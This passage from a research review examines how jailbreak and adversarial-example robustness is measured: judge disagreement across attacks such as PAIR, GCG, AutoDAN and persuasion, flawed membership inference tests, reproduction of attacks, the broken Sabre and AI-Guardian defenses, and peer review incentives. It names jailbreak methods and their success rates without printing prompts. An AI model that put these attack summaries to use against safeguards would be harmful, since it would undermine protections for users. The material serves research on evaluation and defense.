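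On three models with safety training, most of the 37 jailbreaks scored well below the rates in their original papers. Some of the difference arises because StrongREJECT gives partial credit for answers that many papers would count as full successes. Souly and colleagues suggest that exaggeration is "perhaps more common than not", but this is their impression from the attacks they tried, not a measured share of papers. The models were still vulnerable, because an attacker who chose the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request would have scored at least 0.95 on all three.

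Nguyen and colleagues showed in October 2026 how much the choice of judge still matters. Their three judges were keyword matching, a classifier trained on human preferences, and the language model Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. The table gives the number of successes out of 150 (50 requests on each of three models).

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
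|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 144 | 94 | 4 |
| Refinement by another model (PAIR) | 137 | 69 | 31 |
| Rewriting | 132 | 23 | 34 |
| Fictional scenario (DeepInception) | 99 | 0 | 56 |
| Gradient search (GCG) | 99 | 32 | 40 |
| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | 95 | 10 | 55 |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 93 | 10 | 79 |
| Examples of compliance (ICA) | 21 | 2 | 23 |
| None (plain requests) | 19 | 2 | 12 |

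Translation into low-resource languages, for which models have little training data, ranked first by keyword matching and last by the Qwen3 judge. Nguyen and colleagues looked at 50 of Vicuna's final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. One request was for a letter making false accusations to somebody's employer, and Vicuna responded with a sentence describing such a letter. The response contained no refusal phrase, so keyword matching would count it as a successful attack.

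The Qwen3 judge is not always the strictest. For the fictional scenario, it counted 56 successes and the trained classifier counted none. The judges may use different definitions of success or make different mistakes, and Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels to show which judge was right about a given response.

They also sent Llama 2 each plain request 100 times. None of the judges had counted any successes on this model with one attempt per request, but with 100 attempts the success rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the Qwen3 judge. One of the researchers read the responses and estimated the rate at roughly 42%, using personal judgment instead of fixed criteria. Repetition therefore seems to have produced some real successes, but keyword matching counted at least twice as many as there were.

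The study has other limits. Nguyen and colleagues ran the full experiment once and did no significance tests. A gap of 144 to 4 is too large to be chance, but nobody knows how much the closer results in the table would change in a second run. Qwen3-30B helped write the prompts for the persuasion attack and then, as a judge, scored that attack highest. Because the team adapted the attacks to its own models and computing budget, its rates can't be used to check the original papers' figures.

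A judge's mistakes can also make two equally vulnerable models look different. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one attempt per request, the measured rate will on average be

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true attack success rate, α, is 50% for two models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. On the first model, the judge recognizes 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes, which gives a measured rate of 60%. On the second, it recognizes 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, which gives 46%. A judge's errors can differ between models in practice too. The developers of one attack noticed that their judges often mistook a particular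 kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

More attempts increase the effect of such mistakes on the measured success rate. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of failed responses, and these errors are independent, an attack that never works will still appear to succeed on about 39% of requests after fifty attempts at each.

Sometimes an attack result is misleading because the test requests don't clearly violate the policy. The study of 17 jailbreaks used 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests about politics, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, two clearly did not, and seven were borderline. The study had reported success rates above 80% in this category as a failure of OpenAI's models to follow the policy.

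### Tests for training data

A similar mistake has affected membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Researchers use these attacks to measure privacy leaks, look for copyrighted books, and check whether a model has already seen a benchmark's questions. To test an attack, they need texts that were in the training data and texts that were not, and the two groups should otherwise be alike.

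Training a large language model just for such a test costs too much, so many researchers used texts from before a model's training ended as the first group and later texts from the same source as the second.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, built a simple classifier that counts the words in a text and never uses the language model. It cannot detect what the model has memorized, so on a fair test it should do no better than guessing. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. Guessing would score 0.5.

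On a set of Wikipedia excerpts, the word counter scored about 0.99, while the attack published with that dataset had scored 0.74. On a set of copyrighted books, the word counter scored 0.94 and the published attack 0.88. The most useful words in the Wikipedia excerpts were years, such as 2014 and 2023. An attack could therefore score well on these datasets by telling old texts from new ones, regardless of what the model had memorized.

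The first two papers to use this design appeared at ICLR and USENIX Security in 2024. Meeus led one of them and tried to avoid the problem by choosing books with similar original publication dates. At least ten later attacks relied on the same or similar datasets.

Meeus and colleagues then tried nine attacks, five of them new, on data that the developers of an open model had split at random. None did significantly better than guessing. The groups still shared some text, which makes the task harder, and removing more of the overlap made them differ again, so the result does not prove that language models memorize nothing. But it casts more doubt on these papers than a lenient judge does on a jailbreak paper, because a jailbreak with an inflated success rate usually still works sometimes, whereas these attacks may not have detected training data at all.

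### Reproducing attacks from their papers

The largest direct comparison of published and reproduced jailbreak rates is more favorable to attack papers. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that read a jailbreak paper, write a working version of the attack and check the code against the paper. The researchers reproduced 30 attacks, 22 of them with help from the original code, and matched each paper's requests, target model and judge where they could.

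The reproduced rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it, but the average gap, ignoring direction, was 5.7 points, and 24 of the 30 results were within 10 points. The sample included only papers with results on one of two popular sets of requests, so it was not random.

This is consistent with the findings about judges. If Fang and colleagues used the same lenient judge as the original researchers, both teams would get the same inflated rate. Their study shows that most of these published numbers are repeatable, but the numbers may still overstate how often the attacks succeed.

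Error correction was also one-sided. When a reproduced attack fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, another agent looked for the cause and tried to fix it, but nothing similar happened when the reproduced rate was too high. This second pass covered six attacks and reduced their average shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Without it, the average for all 30 attacks would have been one or two points below the published rates, which is still close.

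The improvement suggests that reimplementation mistakes caused much of the original shortfall. One of the six attacks did not improve, although its main logic already matched the original code. Fang and colleagues suspect small details such as the message format and the default limit on response length.

They also reproduced five attacks with and without the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% from the papers alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with a published average of 77.0%. For one complicated attack, having the code raised the success rate by 48.6 percentage points. The five included the attacks that had most exceeded their published rates, so they may not be typical. Still, someone with only the papers could easily have concluded that some of these attacks were much weaker than they are.

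Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the attack success rate ambiguously and that the published code often omits the calculation. Nobody can correct the rate afterwards unless the original researchers kept detailed records of every attempt.

Attacks on image classifiers have the same problem. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that each new gradient-based attack appears to beat its predecessors, but that researchers test them on different models, with different software and amounts of computation. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same limit on the number of calculations. Very few attacks did consistently better than the rest, and they also found five programming errors in existing attack code.

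*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attack called APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with one software library and 26% with another. The score measures how close an attack came to the smallest successful changes that any of the attacks had found, with 100% for a perfect match. Researchers who used the second version as a baseline would have found it easy to beat with a new attack, and those who tested a defense with it would have overestimated their model's robustness.

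### Changes in the target model

Even a well-measured and fully documented success rate applies only to the model tested. Fang and colleagues ran their 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and the same judge. The TAP attack had a published success rate of 94% on GPT-4o and a reproduced rate of 86%, but it never succeeded on the later GPT-5.1. A faulty reproduction is unlikely to explain this, because their code had already worked on GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 was still vulnerable to other attacks, with success rates across the 30 ranging from 0% to 94%.

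Souly and colleagues saw a similar pattern with two versions of GCG, which worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. They suspect that companies had trained the newer models to resist that kind of attack. If so, publishing the attack helped lower its success rate on later models, and a low rate on a new model is weak evidence that the original paper was wrong. A test on the original model would be better evidence, if that model is still available.

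## Whether reviewers can recognize a weak robustness test

The thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had all passed review at a leading conference, which indicated that independent reviewers had found each one "interesting and sound". Reviewers had therefore let weak tests through. But Tramèr and colleagues were specialists who had spent two months on the audit, and a reviewer with several papers to read in a few weeks could hardly have matched them. Two later defenses are better evidence of what reviewers can recognize, because the published results already showed that something was wrong.

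### An impossible accuracy

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), one of the leading computer security conferences, accepted a defense called Sabre for its 2024 meeting. Sabre filters each input to remove an attacker's changes, then passes it to an adversarially trained classifier. Its designers reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the previous best defense.

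They also plotted Sabre's accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST against the size of the changes an attacker may make. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With changes of up to 0.5 per pixel, the graph shows an accuracy of over 60%, according to Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*. His technical paper on the same defense quotes a reading of about 93%. Neither figure can be right, because an attacker with this limit can turn every image into the same gray square, as with the impossible result in the 2020 audit. If *g* is a square in which every pixel is 0.5, no image differs from it by more than 0.5 at any pixel. The model *f* then gives all *n* test images the single label *f*(*g*), so

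$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(g)=y_i] \approx 10\%$$

because the ten digits are about equally common. A model that answers at random does no better on average, since each of its guesses is also right for only about a tenth of the images.

This limit applies to any model and any defense. It shows that the designers' attacks missed changes that would have worked. This does not prove that Sabre's results for smaller changes were wrong, but those at 0.3, the usual maximum for MNIST, needed checking too.

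The designers replied that the theory was sound but did not guarantee that any attack method would find such changes. This amounts to conceding that the graph showed how well certain attacks searched, not how robust the model was, and an attacker can submit a gray square without searching.

### One line of code, four times

Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced the problem to the code Sabre's designers used to test it. When a step in a defense has no useful gradient, an attack needs to approximate that step. Sabre's filter had a useful gradient, but the code used an approximation anyway, which caused gradient masking. Carlini removed the approximation by changing one line. Sabre's accuracy under attack then fell below 5% on MNIST at a perturbation limit of 0.3, and to zero when he ran the attack for 100 steps instead of 7. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also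 fell to zero.

The designers acknowledged the result but said their released code was incomplete. Their new version also rounded the pixel values, a step the paper had not described. They told Carlini they had left it out because it was not an important detail, although the rounding was supposed to stop his attack. The new rounding function also had an error, which made its gradient point away from the changes an attacker needs.

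Carlini corrected for this with another one-line change. Attacks then succeeded every time on a CIFAR-10 model he trained with the designers' code. On MNIST they succeeded 21% of the time, compared with the 13% that a 2017 paper reported for rounding alone, without Sabre.

The designers replied that CIFAR-10 needed a further adjustment, but they did not supply it. Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks and then asked the conference's program chairs for help. After several exchanges with the chairs, he still had no new information. He published his attack on May 6, 2024, about two weeks before the conference.

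Later that month the designers released a trained CIFAR-10 model and code with about 300 changed lines. The model appeared to keep 90% accuracy under attack, but accuracy fell to zero when Carlini disabled one line during the attack. On June 4 the designers removed all the rounding and said this version matched the experiments in the paper, although they had earlier called rounding a necessary part of the defense. When Carlini ran the designers' own test on it, he got 100% accuracy under attack instead of the 93% in the paper. Reversing the direction of the attack's steps reduced accuracy to 4%. He sent the designers the altered images, but they did not confirm whether the attack worked.

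This whole history comes from Carlini. He quotes in full the designers' reply to his criticisms of their tests, but paraphrases their other messages.

Running the original code would probably not have helped a reviewer much. The error was in the test, so anyone who ran it unchanged should have got roughly the same high accuracy as the designers. To find the error, the reviewer would have had to ask why the attack was failing, and the graph was a good reason to do so.

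### A similar paper in 2023

IEEE S&P had accepted a defense with the same kind of problem a year earlier. AI-Guardian covers part of each image with a secret pattern before classifying it, and its designers claimed 98% robustness. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) recovered the secret while staying within AI-Guardian's threat model, and reduced robustness to 8%. The designers acknowledged that the attack worked. Carlini worked out much of the attack from the AI-Guardian paper before he received the designers' code, and he had GPT-4 write all the attack code.

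The AI-Guardian paper reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even with changes of up to 2.0 per pixel. (Carlini's later blog post gives the limit as 2.5.) No defense can withstand changes that large, because a limit of 1.0 already lets an attacker replace any image with any other. The paper also reported a success rate below 15% for an attacker who can overwrite the central 90% of an image, which contains nearly all of an MNIST digit.

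Two such papers in two years do not show how often reviewers make this mistake. Carlini writes that he chose AI-Guardian because a top security conference had accepted it and it was "obviously insecure". He does not quote the reviewers' reports on either paper, so a reviewer may have noticed the impossible figures and been overruled.

### Errors on the page and errors in the code

Carlini and colleagues wrote their 2019 guide partly for reviewers and included a checklist of common flaws. Reviewers can check several items just by reading a paper's results. For example, accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing when the permitted changes are large enough, and a multi-step attack should do better than a single-step one. The table shows where the two IEEE S&P papers failed such checks.

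| Warning sign | Sabre | AI-Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Too much accuracy left after very large changes | Over 60% at a limit of 0.5 | Over 70% at a limit of 2.0 |
| Attacks that should be stronger do worse | An attack with 100 steps does worse than one with a single step | Success on MNIST falls from 20% to under 10% when the limit rises from 0.75 to 1.0 |
| The model does better under attack | Accuracy on spoken commands rises from 83.6% to 95.7% | – |
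| Missing tests | No attack that works without gradients | No attempt to recover the secret pattern |

Sabre's designers said accuracy was higher under attack because their filter removes noise, and removes more of it from altered inputs. Even if this is true, the 95.7% measured under attack cannot be the robust accuracy. An attacker can always leave an input unchanged, so robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, which was 83.6%.

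A contradiction of this kind gives a reviewer stronger grounds for objecting than a missing test does, because it shows that the reported test is wrong. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defense could pass every item on their checklist, and that some of the strongest defenses known in 2019 did not pass them all. A reviewer who rejected every paper with an unchecked item would therefore reject some good ones. But any reviewer could safely disbelieve a reported accuracy of 60% at a limit of 0.5.

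Other faults in the Sabre paper were harder to see. The paper described the defense as robust to adaptive attacks, but the designers told Carlini that they had meant AutoAttack and had never designed an attack against Sabre itself. The paper also compared Sabre with ME-Net, a similar defense, without mentioning that Tramèr and colleagues had broken ME-Net in 2020. A reviewer who remembered the 2020 audit could have noticed the omission without seeing any code.

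The paper also reported that ordinary adversarial training kept only about 30% accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation size of 0.3, when the well-known figure is around 90%. This made Sabre look like a much bigger improvement than it was. The designers said they had used a less compute-intensive version of the training, with 7 attack steps instead of 40. A specialist would have known the usual figure, but other readers had no reason to doubt the comparison.

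Checking code takes far more work than checking a graph. Carlini and colleagues report that the auditors of the ICLR 2018 defenses spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as evaluating them. They recommend that designers release their code and trained models, partly because a conference paper of about eight pages may not have room for every detail of a defense.

Language models can help reviewers read a paper. Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and an image of the Sabre paper, directed it to a particular passage or figure, and asked for one cause for concern. It correctly explained both the impossible accuracy at 0.5 and why accuracy should not be higher under attack than without one. Because Carlini chose where it looked, the exercise does not show that GPT-4 would have found the errors unaided.

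### The supply of expert reviewers

In 2020 Carlini blamed the acceptance of broken defenses partly on a shortage of qualified reviewers. Each major conference received 50 to 100 defense papers, and he thought it very likely that at least one or two went to reviewers who were not experts in robustness tests, which are hard to run and even harder to verify. A few bad defenses would then be accepted by luck, because no expert had reviewed them.

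He did not estimate how many reviewers were competent, so this example uses invented numbers to illustrate the argument. Suppose a conference receives 75 defense papers and randomly assigns four reviewers to each, and 30% of its reviewers can judge a robustness test. The chance that a paper gets no competent reviewer is 0.7⁴, or 24%, which is about 18 of the 75 papers. Another 41%, or about 31 papers, get exactly one, who may have to persuade three colleagues who like the paper.

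Competent reviewers also miss flaws. If each competent reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing a particular flaw, a randomly drawn reviewer has a 15% chance, and the probability that all four reviewers miss it is 0.85⁴, or 52%.

Conferences match reviewers to papers rather than drawing them at random. Reviewers at security conferences can often bid for the papers they want, and at NeurIPS in 2021 area chairs recommended reviewers for each submission. If better matching raised the competent share of defense-paper reviewers from 30% to 60%, only 2.6% of defense papers (0.4⁴) would get no competent reviewer, or about two papers instead of 18.

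The conference could do better with the same number of competent reviewers by spreading them evenly across papers. The 75 papers need 300 reviews. If 30% of reviewers are competent, they write 90 of these, enough for one on every paper with 15 left over. If the rate were below 25%, some papers would have no competent reviewer. The conference also needs to identify competent reviewers, and matching by topic may not be enough. A researcher who published an earlier defense after testing it badly will look like a natural choice to review the next one.

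By 2024 Carlini thought that hundreds or even thousands of people could break such defenses. If he is right, expertise is less scarce than it was in 2020, but some papers are still reviewed without it. He wrote that the IEEE S&P reviewers had been either unable to do the work correctly or too overworked to do so. He guessed that people outside the specialty don't realize how hard these defenses are to build, so they would call in an expert to check a claimed proof of a famous open problem but not a claim of near-perfect robustness.

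### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the 2014 experiment, in which the program chairs sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a larger repeat in 2021, in which neither committee knew that a second one was judging the same paper.

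| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Rejected by both | 101 | 462 |
| Withdrawn by the authors after the first reviews | – | 118 |
| Disagreement, as a share of all papers | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The last two rows look contradictory but describe the same decisions. Most submissions are rejected, and the committees agreed on most of the rejections, which keeps disagreement low as a share of all papers. Agreed rejections have no effect on the list of accepted papers. If both committees accept *a* papers and only one committee accepts another *b*, their two lists contain 2*a* + *b* entries in total, and *b* of those entries would be missing from the other committee's list. The share of accepted papers that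 would change is therefore

$$\frac{b}{2a+b}$$

For 2021 this is 203 / (198 + 203), or 50.6%.

Price, a computer scientist who wrote about the 2014 results at the time, gave the share as 57%. He assumed that each committee had accepted 22.5% of the papers, or 37 or 38, but they had accepted 43 and 44.

The 2014 figures are imprecise because the experiment was small. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that the share of accepted papers on which the committees agreed could be from 38% to 62%. The fall in disagreement from 25.9% to 23.0% could also easily be due to chance, and it depends partly on counting withdrawn papers as agreement. Without those papers, the 2021 figure is 26.6%.

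Reviewers did better than chance in both years. If the 2021 committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of all papers, and each would have rejected about 77% of the papers the other accepted.

Reviewers disagree about many things besides soundness, so these results don't by themselves show that flawed tests get through. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for generally strict or lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed the chairs who had handled disputed papers in 2021. In 48% of the responses, the chair said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In some other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had not, such as an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method.

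The 2021 organizers normally accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless the other committee had found a fatal flaw. They rejected four papers for this reason, or 2% of the 203 disputed papers. In each case, one committee had recommended a paper that the organizers later judged to be fatally flawed. The 2% does not include papers with flaws that both committees overlooked.

Two committees can agree on a flawed paper because both missed the flaw. Suppose each committee independently catches a share *d* of fatally flawed papers and accepts the rest. They will then disagree on 2*d*(1 − *d*) of the flawed papers, which is 50% when each catches half of them and zero when neither catches any. Two committees without an expert on robustness might both have accepted Sabre, and this would have counted as a consistent decision in the experiment. Cortes and Lawrence point out more generally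 that consistent decisions need not be correct, since two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references.

They also compared review scores with later citations. Among papers accepted in 2014, the two had no significant correlation (0.05). Among rejected papers the correlation was weak but significant (0.22), and they conclude that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones. But citations measure influence rather than quality, and researchers can cite a defense many times because they have broken it.

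### What reviewers look for

The most direct evidence about how security reviewers judge papers comes from *Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system* (Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022), which reports interviews with 21 people who had served on the program committees of top security conferences between 2015 and 2019. When asked which criteria they used, 19 mentioned novelty and only nine mentioned correctness. Seven mentioned the quality of the evaluation, and two mentioned whether the contributions were valid and supported the paper's claims.

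The other twelve reviewers may also have considered correctness, since the question was open and some may have thought it too obvious to mention. When asked what would lead them to reject a paper, participants described 52 different faults, including poor experiments and a missing description of the attacker. The sample is small, and only two of the 21 participants listed machine learning or AI security among their research interests. But the answers are consistent with a review process that gives more attention to novelty than to the strength of a test.

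The interviews also give some support to Carlini's argument about experts. Four participants said they do their best with a high-level review when they receive a paper outside their core area, because they can't learn the field in time. Two others take such an assignment as a sign that the paper doesn't belong at the conference, and Soneji and colleagues report that reviewers frequently reject papers for that reason. Reviewers who lack expertise can therefore reject a sound defense as well as accept a bad one.

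Workload adds to the problem. Four of the 21 participants complained about how many reviews people take on when they serve on several committees. Eighteen had passed reviews on, often to doctoral students, although many supervised the result.

More recently, Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025), in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, used GPT-5 to check one review of each paper accepted at ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, 4,244 reviews in all. They chose these conferences partly because the reviews predate ChatGPT and so were almost certainly written by people. GPT-5 picked out statements about a paper's content that it could check against the paper and the authors' replies. It judged 87.6% of them correct at ICLR and 81.1% at NeurIPS. With about nine such statements per review, this comes to between one and two mistakes in a typical review.

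A review can be free of such mistakes and still miss a weak attack, because this measure covers only what the reviewer wrote. Rao and colleagues therefore also measured what share of a paper's claims each review mentioned, excluding the opening summary, where reviewers often just rephrase the abstract. The average was 48% at ICLR and 46% at NeurIPS.

Four reviewers who each picked 48% of the claims independently would together mention about 93% of them. Reviewers probably concentrate on the same headline results, so the real figure is likely to be lower. Mentioning a claim also takes much less effort than checking it. None of these studies gave reviewers a defense paper with a known flaw to see how many would find it.

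## What authors gain and lose by testing their own defense hard

When reviewers miss weak tests, authors can publish a defense without a strong one. Carlini argued in 2020 that authors also have little reason to run a strong test on their own initiative. His argument has three premises:

1. Strong tests take time, and authors have a limited amount of it.
2. Nobody requires authors to run them.
3. If a strong test breaks the defense, all the authors have is a negative result, and conferences do not accept negative results.

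A team that has spent six months building a defense has little to gain from seriously trying to break it. Carlini does not believe that anyone plans to run a bad test. Authors have more work than time, and an attack that no reviewer will ask for is easy to skip.

He argued from experience and gave no figures for the premises. For specialists, at least, time may be the smaller problem. Carlini and three colleagues broke the thirteen defenses they studied in two months. That is at most eight months of work for one person, or less than three weeks per defense. Less experienced authors would need longer, but even two months would be short compared with the six they spent on the defense. The paper's fate after the testing probably matters more than the time.

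### When a strong test pays

A small model makes the argument easier to examine. Let *p* be the chance that a new defense survives a strong test, *a* the chance that a conference accepts a paper whose defense appears sound, and *d* the chance that reviewers catch a weak test and reject the paper for it. Assume that every defense passes a weak test, that reviewers always recognize a strong one, and that authors never submit a defense they have broken. The chances of acceptance are then

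$$\text{strong test: } p\,a \qquad\qquad \text{weak test: } (1-d)\,a$$

If the strong test takes no extra time or money, it gives the authors a better chance than the weak test when *p* > 1 − *d*. The numbers in the following examples are invented. If *p* is 0.2, the strong test is better only if reviewers catch more than four out of five weak tests (*d* > 0.8). If they catch only 30%, the weak test gives the authors a chance of 0.7*a* and the strong test 0.2*a*.

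The acceptance rate cancels out, so a more selective conference does not by itself favor either kind of test. It matters once the strong test has a cost. Let *c* be the chance of an acceptance that the authors give up by not spending the time on another paper. Strong testing then pays when

$$p > 1 - d + \frac{c}{a}$$

With *p* at 0.2, *a* at 30% and *c* at 3 percentage points, authors gain from strong testing only if *d* is above 0.9. If *a* is only 15%, they gain nothing from it even when reviewers catch every weak test.

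Weak testing can spread even if no author makes this calculation. Suppose that 200 teams each build a defense and that half of them always test strongly, on principle. As before, *p* is 0.2, *d* is 0.3 and *a* is 30%. Of the 100 careful teams' defenses, 20 survive, and the conference accepts 6 of them. The other 100 teams test weakly and all submit. Reviewers catch 30 of their weak tests, and the conference accepts 21 of the remaining 70 papers. The careful teams are half of the total but have only 6 of the 27 accepted papers. If acceptances decide who gets jobs and students, weak testing may become more common as a result.

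About 17 of the 21 weakly tested defenses would fail a strong test. That leaves about 10 sound defenses among the 27 accepted papers, or 38%, although only 20% of all defenses were sound. The share of published defenses that survive an audit can be higher than *p* because careful authors never submitted their failures.

Authors can also send a rejected paper to another conference, which makes *d* matter less. With *p* at 0.2 and *d* at 0.8, both kinds of test give the same 6% chance of acceptance at one conference. If the authors try up to three conferences and the decisions are independent, the chance rises to 13% with the strong test and 17% with the weak one. Resubmitting helps more with the weak test because each new group of reviewers may overlook the problem, whereas a defense that failed the strong test is never submitted.

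Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process*, found that papers posted online more than three months before the ICLR deadline did better than newer ones in every year from 2017 to 2020. They think other conferences had probably rejected many of these papers, so an earlier rejection seems to do little lasting harm, though some authors will have improved their papers before resubmitting. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, suspected that reviewers sometimes accept a flawed paper with strong results because, if they reject it, the next reviewers may not even notice the flaw.

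Nobody has measured *d* for defense papers. It is lower than the chance that reviewers notice a weak test, because they may notice it and still recommend acceptance. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?*, used language software to classify the comments in ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2020. Most reviews with a score above 6 contained no criticism of novelty, motivation or presentation, but some did criticize the experiments. Less confident reviewers also gave higher scores. In 2020, the least confident reviews averaged 4.7 and the most confident 3.7. These figures cover all of machine learning, but they suggest that a weak test hurts a paper's chances least when the reviewers are not experts.

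Authors who find a weakness through strong testing can try to repair it, an important benefit that the model leaves out. If they succeed in a quarter of the cases where the first version fails, *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the required *d* falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

### Reputation and negative results

Authors may also fear that somebody will break their defense after publication. Let *L* be the reputation that authors of a published but unsound defense can expect to lose, as a fraction of what the publication was worth to them. Let *n* be the chance that authors who break their own defense can publish the break, and suppose that such a paper is worth as much to them as a defense paper. Strong testing then pays when

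$$p\,a + (1-p)\,n \;>\; (1-d)\,a\,\big[1-(1-p)\,L\big]$$

With the earlier values of *p* = 0.2, *d* = 0.3 and *a* = 30%, if authors have no chance of publishing the break, strong testing is the better choice for them only when *L* is above 0.89. If auditors ever examine only half of the unsound defenses, reaching that threshold would require the loss from each exposure to be about 1.8 times what the authors gained from publication. If reputation plays no role, *n* must be above 19%. Negative results could therefore change the authors' choice even if they were harder to publish than working defenses.

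There is little evidence on how much reputation authors lose. In *Position*, an essay on how conferences handle errors, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) write that machine learning authors rarely withdraw an accepted paper, even when they acknowledge a mistake. They also write that critiques tend to attract less attention than the papers they target. In one of their examples, a published critique of a well-known paper on why adversarial examples exist has 2% as many citations as the original. They acknowledge that some of their observations come from anecdotes and personal experience. Well-known audits such as Carlini's are probably more visible than most critiques.

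Careful authors can also gain a good reputation, as the designers of adversarial training did. But this happens only in the rare case that a defense works and others adopt it.

Carlini's claim that people do not accept negative results was a general impression. Since then, at least one conference, NeurIPS (2026), has added a contribution type called Negative Results to its main track. The reviewing guidelines require authors to explain the result through deeper analysis, not just report that an experiment turned out worse than they hoped. The result must also contradict a popular belief and change how researchers approach an important question, but the authors do not have to offer a remedy.

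Most defenses broken by their own designers would not meet this standard, because after so many audits few researchers would be surprised that another defense had failed. A team might qualify by showing that its defense failed because of a principle that many other designers rely on. It would have to choose this category when submitting, because neither authors nor reviewers can change it later.

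Because results also have to be surprising, the same attack is worth more to other researchers than to the defense's designers. The 2020 audit of thirteen defenses, published at NeurIPS, was interesting because other people had believed those defenses worked. If the designers had found the same weaknesses before submitting, there would have been no such belief to contradict, and probably no paper.

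Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers ask themselves, "Might I have accepted this paper if the authors had done a worse job?" If the answer is yes, the extra work did not help the paper get accepted. In their example, one paper offers a simple idea that improves performance and also reports two negative results. Another combines three ideas to get the same improvement but doesn't test which of them matter. They think reviewers should prefer the first paper. A conference could also accept a study before its results exist, which would remove the penalty for a negative result.

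### Claims that cover every threat model

Carlini's biggest concern about how conferences accepted defenses in 2020 was the scope of the claims. As far as he could tell, authors could get a defense accepted only by claiming that it worked in every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy. He knew of good papers that made narrower claims and never got into a conference. He thought that basically any paper with strong results for all threat models was wrong, and he preferred modest results from good tests. He did not name the narrower papers or say how many there were, so this is one specialist's impression.

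A preference for broad claims would also weaken the tests behind them, because authors would have to divide their testing time. Authors with 30 days for testing could spend them all on one threat model, or ten on each of three. A broader claim is also less likely to be true. If a hypothetical defense had a 60% chance of surviving a strong test in each of three threat models, and the chances were independent, it would have only about a 22% chance of surviving all three.

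Authors who test strongly should therefore make the narrow claim, unless reviewers are at least about 2.8 times as likely to accept the broad one (0.6 / 0.216). Authors who test weakly lose nothing by making the broad claim, because their defense will pass in all three threat models anyway, so even a slight preference for broad claims among reviewers is enough to persuade them. The paper with the broad claim then looks more thorough, because it has three sets of results and the paper with the narrow claim has one.

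*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a defense that is useful only within limits. An attacker usually has to send a deployed model many similar queries before fooling it, so a detector can compare each new query with the user's last 50 and raise an alarm when two are nearly the same. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, a standard attack succeeded in all 100 trials without a detector and in 7 with one called Blacklight. When the attacker sent harmless queries in between, the attack succeeded in up to 25 trials, and with even more harmless queries it succeeded almost every time.

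This defense would fail as a general claim of robustness, but Eykholt and colleagues value it because it slows attackers down and gives the operator time to respond. They argue that researchers overlook such measures because they test the model in isolation, under the worst possible conditions. All 31 defenses against adversarial examples in an IBM software library either filter the inputs or try to make the model itself more robust.

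### Counting attack and defense papers

If defenses are harder to publish than attacks, the literature should contain fewer of them. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (May 2026) counts the attack and defense papers cited in 16 systematization papers, which are surveys that organize existing research on a topic. Excluding duplicates, it finds 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, or 1.24 attacks for every defense. The ratio differs greatly between conferences.

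| Where the cited papers appeared | Attack papers per defense paper |
|---|---|
| All security venues | 2.10 |
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | 3.00 |
| All AI venues | 1.12 |
| CVPR (computer vision) | 4.64 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |

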